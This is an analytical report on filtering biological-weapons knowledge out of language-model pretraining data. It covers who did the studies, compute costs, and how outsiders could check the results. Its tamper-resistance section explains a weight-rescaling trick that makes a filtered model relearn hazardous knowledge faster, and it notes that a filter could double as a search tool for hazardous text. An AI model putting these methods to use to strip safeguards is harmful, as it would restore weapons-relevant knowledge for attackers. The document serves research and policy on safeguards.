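The paper by O'Brien and colleagues has ten authors, three from EleutherAI and seven from UK AISI. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI had the original idea. Kyle O'Brien, also of EleutherAI, led the filtering and pretraining and produced the two corrected versions of WMDP-Bio. Stephen Casper of UK AISI led the work on circuit breaking and the attacks on the models. O'Brien and Casper share first authorship and wrote much of the text. Another EleutherAI researcher and four from UK AISI helped with technical work, logistics and writing. Biderman advised, as did two senior UK AISI researchers,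 Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal.

Both sides built on their own earlier work. The models have the same design as Pythia, which all three EleutherAI authors had helped to create. Casper had co-written Che and colleagues' comparison of tampering attacks. The team chose circuit breaking because of that comparison and modelled some of its attacks on it. One man built the filter and another led the attacks on the filtered models, which gives some protection against the tests being too easy, though both men had a stake in the joint result.

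Oxford's part is harder to separate. Gal and Xander Davies were the only authors with an Oxford affiliation, and both were also at UK AISI. University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* describes the work as that of "department researchers, together with" the other two institutions, and calls Gal the senior author. The paper, however, lists Biderman last, the usual place for the senior author in this field.

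### Who supplied the computing

CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, donated the chips EleutherAI used to develop the filters. The tampering experiments ran on Isambard, a British research cluster. O'Brien and colleagues thank GW4, an alliance of four British universities, and the Met Office, the national weather service, for maintaining the cluster.

Pretraining needed far more computing than either. In the acknowledgements, the team thanks Prime Intellect, a computing company, for help with hardware faults during pretraining, but doesn't say who paid for the $476,000 computing contract or name any frontier lab as a donor. A Cambridge fellowship in AI safety partly funded O'Brien.

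### Anthropic's parallel experiment

None of the authors lists a frontier lab as an affiliation either. Chen and colleagues describe the EleutherAI and UK AISI work as "concurrent" with their own. The dates support this, because the two weeks between the publications would hardly have been enough to build several classifiers and train pairs of models at different thresholds in response to someone else's paper. Anthropic's post cites the other paper, however, so the team had read it before publishing.

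O'Brien's reactions also suggest that he had no inside knowledge of Anthropic's work. He wrote that it was exciting to see both teams reach the same broad conclusion with different methods. When Jerry Wei later explained why Anthropic preferred other safeguards, O'Brien asked publicly how the company had filtered its data and whether it had run the experiments.

The two projects have some links. Both teams tested their models with questions from WMDP, and Anjali Gopal, who co-wrote the benchmark, is also an author of Anthropic's post. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research by Tomek Korbak, one of the UK AISI authors, on changing pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues used an Anthropic model to write test questions, but any paying customer could have done that. They also open their paper with warnings from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI that the companies' models might soon give,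 or already be giving, serious help with weapons.

The teams drew on the same literature and tools, but these links don't amount to collaboration. Informal advice is harder to rule out, because O'Brien and colleagues thank 21 people for helpful discussions without listing their employers.

The main filtering studies divide up as follows:

| Study | Where the authors worked | Largest model, in parameters |
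|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | EleutherAI, UK AISI, Oxford | 6.9 billion |
| Chen and colleagues | Anthropic | "Medium" |
| Wallace and colleagues | OpenAI | 117 billion |
| Rathi and Radford | Anthropic and Stanford; independent | 1.8 billion |
| Roland and colleagues | AE Studio, with Anthropic | 5 billion |
| Maiwald and colleagues | UK AISI, Oxford, SecureBio and others | 3 billion (proteins) |

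SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has worked with both OpenAI and UK AISI. It reviewed and tested OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss in 2025, and Aaron Maiwald, one of the first authors of the 2026 protein study, is affiliated with it. These were separate projects on different kinds of model, so they aren't evidence that OpenAI and UK AISI worked together on filtering.

### What each kind of body could do

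EleutherAI was limited by money and size, but it has no commercial model to protect, so it could publish almost everything, including the filtered models, the unfiltered comparison model and the code. O'Brien has described the paper as one of only a handful from outside the frontier companies to train language models from scratch.

A government institute can bring in specialists whom few machine-learning groups employ. UK AISI's chemical and biological team includes virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists and biosecurity experts alongside engineers, according to a 2026 job advertisement. The team studies what AI models can do in chemistry and biology and how well technical safeguards reduce the risk of misuse.

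The 2025 experiment made little visible use of that expertise. Its tests were multiple-choice questions from a public benchmark and from published abstracts, and UK AISI was credited mainly for its skill in attacking models. The institute could make better use of its position by having its biologists test whether a filtered model gives less help with a realistic project, which none of the filtering studies in the table did.

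Only the companies have trained models of frontier size, and they know exactly what text went into them. They also have tools that outsiders lack, such as versions of their best models without refusal training. But they have commercial reasons to keep their data and methods private, and they haven't published a comparison of a filtered and an unfiltered model of frontier size that are otherwise identical, which is the experiment outsiders most need.

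The three abilities therefore complement each other in principle, but no experiment in the table combines them. Combining them would require a company to pay for a second training run, let government specialists test both models and allow unflattering results to be published. It might be easier for a company to train a matched pair of models well below the size of its best one, and for UK AISI to test them without either side releasing the weights.

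### The delayed scaling study

This division has most directly affected research into larger models. In early 2026, O'Brien wrote that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research, an AI safety research group, wanted to study how filtering works as models grow but had been "bottlenecked by compute constraints". He was optimistic that they could do this in 2026, though perhaps not until the second half. He added that he would be delighted if Anthropic had already done this research internally and published it.

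Rough arithmetic shows why such a study is expensive. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with ten times as many parameters needs a hundred times as much computation. For 70 billion parameters, the 120P² estimate gives

120 × (7 × 10¹⁰)² ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations,

or about 26 times the standard estimate for one EleutherAI model. If chip-hours rose in proportion from the 15,600 or so for that model, a filtered and an unfiltered model of this size would together take about 810,000 chip-hours. At $4 per chip-hour, that is about $3.2 million, nearly seven times the contract that covered all of EleutherAI's pretraining runs. A proper scaling study would also need smaller pairs and some repeated runs.

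Other groups have since answered part of the question. In their October 2026 review of earlier work, Maiwald and colleagues name two scaling studies on language models, by Rathi and Radford and by Roland and colleagues. Both had authors with links to Anthropic, so O'Brien partly got what he wanted. However, the largest model in either study had 5 billion parameters, fewer than the EleutherAI models, and neither study filtered text specifically about biological weapons. The review does not cite EleutherAI and Geodesic Research's own study. O'Brien's statement is the latest public information on the two groups' shortage of computing for that study, and there is no sign that they have since obtained the computing they wanted.

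### UK AISI's protein study

By October 2026, UK AISI was doing filtering research without EleutherAI. The protein-model study has twelve authors, seven of whom worked at the institute. The other five worked independently or at Oxford, SecureBio or the Broad Institute, an American biomedical research centre. None of the twelve was at EleutherAI or a frontier lab. The study shares no authors with the 2025 paper, and the Oxford researchers on the two papers came from different departments.

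The team used Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that the University of Bristol operates with government funding. Training the largest protein model took about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations by the standard estimate, roughly a quarter of the figure for one EleutherAI model. UK AISI and its partners could therefore run pretraining experiments of this size on public computing. But they published less than EleutherAI had, and kept the weights private because their results show how easily someone can undo a filter.

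The study grew out of academic work on biosecurity more than out of the EleutherAI project. Maiwald and Oliver Crook, one of the senior authors, had also worked on the Evo 2 fine-tuning study by Black and colleagues and helped propose restricting the most sensitive pathogen data. Maiwald and colleagues call their results "encouraging" for such controls. The evidence for that view comes from their measurements, regardless of who proposed the policy, but their experiment did not test whether a government could keep such data from an attacker.

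### The AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026, the British government announced a new AI Biosecurity Lab as part of a wider AI spending package. The package includes £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* reports that £100 million of this will go to the Lab and £65 million to developing countermeasures against pathogens.

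The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which appears to reprint the government's description of the Lab, lists up to £200 million more from companies. OpenAI is contributing £100 million in computing and credits for using its models, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that applies AI to biology, will collaborate on research. The companies are therefore mostly contributing the use of their own products, so it would be misleading to add their contribution to the public money and describe the total as a £300 million budget.

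This arrangement is between the government and two frontier labs, and its published remit doesn't mention filtering, training data or safeguards inside AI models. The Lab will initially work on detecting emerging biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. The Hindustan Times says it has a second objective, to "ensure AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon". The government says, less specifically, that the Lab's research will strengthen resilience to biological risks, "including those enabled by advances in AI". That could include a future filtering project, but the announcement doesn't commit the Lab to one.

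The form of the support also suggests that it is meant for work other than filtering. Model credits pay for the use of models that a company has already trained, whereas filtering research requires training new ones from scratch. OpenAI's offer of computing could in principle help with that, although the announcement doesn't say whether the Lab may use it to train models. The promised access would give approved biologists more help from capable models, which is almost the opposite of what filtering is for. The companies could do both by offering a filtered model to the public and a more knowledgeable one to the Lab, much as O'Brien has suggested, but the announcement contains no such plan.

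Anthropic and the UK government are also linked through staff. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026; the sums are in pounds, not euros) reports that Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic, used to be the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Clifford praised the Lab on Anthropic's behalf. His move shows that the company and the government are close, but it is not evidence that they have worked together on filtering.

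UK AISI is more likely than the Lab to do further government research on the subject, because its chemical and biological team already studies safeguards. The Lab will be a separate, independent nonprofit. The same spending package gives UK AISI an extra £120 million, but neither CNA nor Reid reports how much of it, if any, will go to pretraining experiments.

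## What each side could check about the other's results

EleutherAI and UK AISI published enough for Anthropic or OpenAI to test most of their results, but the companies published much less. How much each side can check also depends on which part of a result is in doubt. Saying that filtering worked combines four claims: the filter removed the hazardous text, the model has less hazardous knowledge as a result, it kept its useful abilities, and the lost knowledge is hard to restore.

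### What each claim requires

To check the removal, someone needs the original text and either the filter or a list of what it removed. Harmless documents that the filter removed by mistake are easy to find, because a checker can read a sample of the removed ones. Hazardous documents that it missed are much harder to find because they are rare. If a checker reads n retained documents at random and none is hazardous, the 95% upper limit on the hazardous share is about

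3 / n.

About 375 million pretraining documents passed EleutherAI's blocklist. If a checker read 3,000 of them and found none hazardous, the hazardous share would probably be below 0.1%, but that could still be as many as 375,000 documents. A checker would do better to build a second classifier independently and read the documents it ranks as most suspicious.

An outside checker can test whether filtering reduced a model's hazardous knowledge without seeing the training data. The checker needs a test of that knowledge and an unfiltered model with otherwise identical training, so that any difference in scores comes from the filter or from chance. The checker can use the same two models to test whether useful abilities survived, but should choose some of the tests, because a developer who tests only general knowledge could miss a loss of skill in vaccine research.

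Checking tamper resistance takes the weights, or at least permission to fine-tune the model, along with suitable text for the attack. The comparison model matters here too. If F(t) is the filtered model's score after t tokens of fine-tuning and U is the unfiltered model's starting score, the recovered share of the loss is

R(t) = (F(t) − F(0)) / (U − F(0)).

EleutherAI reports average scores of 39.7% for the unfiltered model and 29.9% for the Strong Filter model across the two corrected versions of WMDP-Bio. If an attack raised the filtered model's score by five points, it would reverse about half of that 9.8-point drop. A checker without the unfiltered model could measure the five-point rise but couldn't tell how much of the drop it reversed.

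### What EleutherAI released and withheld

EleutherAI released the code and all 18 models. It also published copies saved during training, 101 per model from pretraining and 11 per model from annealing. Other researchers can use these copies to track how the filtered and unfiltered models diverged.

The public collection from O'Brien and colleagues also contains all the unfiltered training data, including 89 million documents for annealing. It includes the corrected WMDP-Bio questions and even an untrained model with random weights. According to the collection's notes, the paper leaves out the results of five of the models, so outsiders can test versions that the team did not write up. (The paper has also changed. O'Brien and colleagues posted it on 8 August 2025 and revised it on 17 February 2026, so anyone comparing figures should note the version.)

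The main thing O'Brien and colleagues held back was their "dataset of filtered pretraining data", a step they describe as a precaution. The collection doesn't list the blocklist or the trained classifier either. The paper explains how the team made both, and the unfiltered data is public, so another group could run a similar filter on the same text, though the results would not be exactly the same. The claim about removal is therefore the hardest of the four to check, even in the most open of these experiments.

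Checking a result with one fine-tuning attack costs about $50 in computing. Retraining a filtered model from scratch would cost about $62,000 at $4 per chip-hour, plus about $12,000 to run the filter.

A cheaper check on the training itself would be to repeat one short stretch of it. Neighbouring pretraining checkpoints are about 5 billion tokens apart, out of 550 billion in total, so one stretch takes roughly

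(5 / 550) × 15,600 ≈ 142 chip-hours,

or less than $600. If the repeated stretch ends close to the published checkpoint, the developer probably used the stated data and settings for it. The checker would also need the order of the documents and the state of the optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights. EleutherAI's model page says the team is still uploading the original checkpoints and optimiser states. For the filtered models, the checker would need the withheld dataset as well.

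### A dispute over tamper resistance

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) make the most direct outside challenge so far in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They downloaded the Strong Filter and unfiltered models and fine-tuned both on WMDP-Bio. Their results agree with the original finding that the filtered model learns more slowly, but they dispute that the missing knowledge is the reason.

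Their argument uses a mathematical symmetry in the model. To decide which earlier words matter for the next one, a language model computes a query vector q and a key vector k and takes their dot product. If someone multiplies the query weights by a number α and divides the key weights by α, the dot product stays the same:

(αq) · (k/α) = q · k.

The rescaled model gives the same answers, apart from rounding, but learns differently. In terms of the original weights, plain gradient descent multiplies query-weight updates by 1/α² and key-weight updates by α². With α = 8, the key weights move 64 times as far in each step and the query weights one sixty-fourth as far. An attacker can make this change in a single pass over those weights, with no extra data or training.

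The researchers ran each attack for 293 updates with three random seeds:

| Model | Rescaling | Median updates to reach 60% on the training examples | Final accuracy on the training examples | Final accuracy on held-out examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Strong Filter | None | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strong Filter | α = 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | α = 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

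A favourable rescaling of the weights let the filtered model learn the training examples as fast as the unfiltered one, while an unfavourable rescaling made the unfiltered model learn them more slowly than the filtered one, even though it still contained everything it had learned before. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the tamper resistance reported in the 2025 paper is an artefact of how the weights are scaled, and that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance.

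That conclusion goes further than the experiment. The main result compares a rescaled filtered model with an unfiltered model that was not rescaled. An attacker could rescale either one, so the right comparison is between the fastest version of each. Held-out examples are a better test of recovered knowledge than training examples, which a model can memorise. On the held-out examples, the rescaled filtered model was still six points behind, although three seeds are too few to be sure of a gap that size. Slowing down the unfiltered model would not protect it, because an attacker could reverse the change.

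The attack also differed greatly from the original one, using plain gradient descent for 293 updates instead of about 10,000 steps on scientific papers. The researchers note that other optimisers need separate analysis. The experiment doesn't explain why the filtered models' scores stayed flat after training on Wikipedia while circuit breaking quickly failed.

Their mathematical argument is more convincing. Deeb and Roger had defined knowledge as removed when the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero. Rosati and colleagues show that this condition can't guarantee slow relearning. Take a model with one weight a that predicts ax, where x is either 1 or −1 and the right answer is x itself. It starts with a = 0, so its output reveals nothing about the answer. The loss is

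L = (a − 1)² / 2,

and its slope at a = 0 is −1. One step of gradient descent with step size 1 moves a to 1, and the model is then always right.

WMDP-Bio tests many separate facts, and a model can't infer most of them from one rule. Even with rescaling, an attacker still has to supply facts that the model has never seen and can't work out. But the number of steps needed to learn them depends on the attack, so the 10,000 steps measured for one set of attacks are not a guaranteed minimum. Rosati and colleagues say their result limits what a developer can certify but doesn't make filtering useless. They plan to release their code on publication, but anyone can already try the rescaling on the public models.

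*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) tests whether a filtered model from the EleutherAI project can pass on its lack of hazardous knowledge by acting as the teacher for Zephyr-7B-beta, an open-weight model that was never filtered for biology. It compares the resulting copy of Zephyr with one that Li and colleagues treated with RMU. Both copies then go through four passes of fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This can show whether ordinary fine-tuning brings the knowledge back, but it can't confirm or refute the claim about long attacks with biology papers.

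Glarou and Jaggi, like the other groups that compared filtering with unlearning, trained their own, smaller models, so their results are not a check on the figures in the 2025 paper.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI left out

Chen and colleagues describe their method clearly enough for another company to try something similar, but not in enough detail for anyone to repeat the experiment. They call the model size "medium" without giving a parameter count, and they don't name the pretraining data or say how many tokens the models trained on. They also leave out the share of documents the filter removed, which EleutherAI reports for every version of its filter.

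Anthropic did not release the classifier or the examples used to train it. Chen and colleagues refer readers to an earlier paper that includes an example constitution for such a classifier. The example shows roughly what the classifier looks for, but not which documents it would flag. Chen and colleagues also don't specify which WMDP questions they used.

Outsiders also cannot test the two models, because Anthropic has not released them. Putting WMDP questions to Claude tests a different model, with later training and possibly different data. The 33% reduction is therefore known only from Anthropic's own account.

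OpenAI's gpt-oss is easier to examine because its weights are public. Anyone can measure its knowledge and try to fine-tune it, but outsiders don't have the filter, the removed documents or an unfiltered version of the model. They usually have even less to examine for closed models. O'Brien and colleagues list documents from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that mention filtering pretraining data for harmful content. None of these documents gives precise details of what the company removed, how much, by what method, or how it judged the result.

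The table shows what an outside checker can do in each case, using only public material and ordinary customer access.

| Claim | Evidence needed | O'Brien and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | gpt-oss | Closed frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter removed the hazardous text | Original data, and the filter or a list of removed documents | Partly: the original data is public, but the filtered data is not | No | No | No |
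| The model knows less as a result | Filtered and unfiltered models, and a test | Yes | No | Knowledge can be tested, but not the effect of the filter | Only the answers the model gives |
| Useful abilities survived | The same models, and tests of neighbouring subjects | Yes | No | Abilities can be tested, but not what the filter cost | Only the abilities that remain |
| The loss resists tampering | Weights or fine-tuning access, attack text, and an unfiltered model | Yes | No, and Anthropic did not test it | An attack is possible, but not a measure of the share recovered | Usually no |

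Companies can check open work more easily than outsiders can check company work. Anthropic could download EleutherAI's models, test them with private questions, and attack them with far more computing than the original team had. It could also run a version of the open filter on its own data. EleutherAI can't do any of this with Anthropic's experiment. So far, the filtering studies that Anthropic researchers have co-written used other models, and none of them reran EleutherAI's attack.

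UK AISI has not always been as open as it was in 2025. Besides the weights of their protein models, Maiwald and colleagues withheld the filtered data and the fine-tuning code as an information hazard. They describe the experiment in enough detail for another well-equipped group to repeat it, but that group would have to train its own models before it could run the attack.

Access to weights without a comparison model can also lead to weak conclusions. Wei and colleagues tested whether the filtered genome model Evo 2 contained information about virulence, the severity of the disease a virus causes. They trained a simple readout of its internal activations on 37 examples from influenza A. The readout did 77% better than one from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which they took to mean that Evo 2 had probably learned harmful knowledge despite the filter. But Llama is a text model, so Evo 2 could have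 done better just because it had learned to process DNA sequences.

### Interpreting a low score

Suppose a company releases a model that averages 30% on the two corrected versions of WMDP-Bio and says it filtered the training data. Filtering is one of several possible explanations for that score.

The company might have used unlearning. In EleutherAI's results, the Strong Filter model averages 29.9% and the unfiltered model with circuit breaking averages 29.3%. The sampling error is about a percentage point, so no one could tell the two models apart by these scores, even though the unfiltered one trained on all the hazardous text.

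Refusals could also produce the score if the testing software reads the model's written answers and counts a refusal as wrong. A model that would get 72% of the questions right but refuses 58% of them scores

0.42 × 72% ≈ 30%.

A score far below 25% would be a clue, because random guessing would average about 25%. The checker can mostly avoid the problem by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the four answers, which usually requires access to the weights. The model may also simply be weak. A general test such as MMLU would reveal this, but it might miss a model that is good at programming and law but was trained on little biology.

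Further tests would narrow down the explanation. The patterns below are what the earlier experiments and the reasoning above would lead one to expect:

| Explanation | General knowledge | After fine-tuning on harmless text | After a little fine-tuning on biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Normal | Score stays low | Score rises slowly |
| Unlearning or circuit breaking | Normal or slightly reduced | Score often jumps | Score jumps |
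| Refusal training | Normal | Refusals may weaken and the score rise | Score jumps |
| General weakness | Low | Score stays low | Score rises slowly |
| Little biology in the original data | Normal in other subjects | Score stays low | Score rises slowly |

The fine-tuning curves help distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. A checker should try several learning rates, optimisers and rescalings, since work by Rosati and colleagues shows that a single slow curve may result from a poorly chosen attack. A newer unlearning method might also resist a short attack and look like filtering.

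Even perfect curves can't show why the knowledge is missing. The last row of the table matches the first almost exactly, because a model that never saw virology behaves the same whether the company removed the papers or never collected them. The reason hardly matters to someone worried only about misuse, but it matters a great deal to another developer who is deciding whether to buy or copy the filter.

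Comparison with an unfiltered model would settle most of this. If that model scored 60%, the filter would probably account for most of the difference, but if it scored 31%, the filter would have had almost nothing to remove. The checker would still have to trust the company that the two training runs were otherwise the same, or inspect the data and training records.

### Official and third-party access

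UK AISI tests some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release. This kind of access can include versions without refusal training or with the safeguards outside the model switched off, which would rule out refusals as the reason for a low score. A company can give the institute this access without showing it the pretraining data.

The institute could learn more if it were allowed to fine-tune the model. O'Brien and colleagues cite several papers arguing that a model which withstands many kinds of tampering probably lacks the ability in question. The institute could run such attacks on the company's computers, so the weights would never have to leave. To measure what the filter contributed, it would also need an unfiltered model, which the company may never have trained.

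The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the official template, developers list the largest sources and the main web domains, and describe in general terms how they removed illegal content. The summary doesn't show which pages a weapons filter removed from a domain, and the description of illegal content needn't cover the removal of virology papers, since most of them are legal.

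The Act also requires technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can request. It must cover where the data came from and how the developer selected, cleaned and filtered it. Open-source models are exempt from this duty unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. The developer writes this description itself, but the Commission can ask for more information and can evaluate the model, with access to source code if necessary. It could use those powers to question a filtering claim, though the public might not see the answer.

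The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists filtering training data as one possible safety measure. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. Companies whose models pose a systemic risk must report their safety measures to the AI Office and in many cases bring in outside evaluators. The code doesn't require a developer to filter its data, train an unfiltered model for comparison or hand over the data.

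The newest way to check a lab's results would be to embed third-party evaluators in the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed Anthropic to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match it. Embedded evaluators could in principle examine the filter, read samples of the removed text and see the training records, none of which is possible by testing a finished model. But the commitment doesn't by itself give them a right to see pretraining data. The terms of their access determine whether they can see it and whether they can publish unfavourable findings.

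The outside reviewers of gpt-oss saw unpublished details of the data OpenAI used in its fine-tuning attack, which is a small precedent for confidential access. OpenAI could extend that arrangement to its pretraining filter without new technology, and UK AISI's biologists could judge the documents the filter removed.

### What secrecy protects

Competition and copyright suits, the commercial reasons that O'Brien and colleagues give, explain why a company would keep its training data private, but not why it would withhold the share of documents that a weapons filter removed. That share reveals very little about the rest of the data.

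The security argument for keeping a filter private is stronger, because a good filter for hazardous text is also a good search tool for it. Someone with the classifier could run it on a public web crawl and keep the highest-scoring pages. With a list of the removed documents, they wouldn't even need to do that. An attacker who fine-tunes a filtered model may be short of suitable text, so publishing the filter could remove the main obstacle it was meant to create. Publishing it could also help someone rewrite hazardous text to get past it.

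EleutherAI could be more open because it worked with a proxy for weapons knowledge and its released models are weaker than other open models of their size. Even so, it withheld the filtered data. A company whose filter targets actual weapons information has a stronger case for caution, although EleutherAI's attack using removed documents worked less well than the one using papers selected by experts.

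If published, a list of the documents a filter removed would help an attacker most, followed by the trained classifier and the blocklist. Model sizes, the share of text removed, estimated error rates and the scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model would hardly help. A company could publish those figures and let UK AISI or another qualified body inspect the rest in confidence. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the filtered dataset before training. The fingerprint would reveal none of the text, but an inspector could later use it to confirm that the company had not swapped in a different dataset for the inspection.
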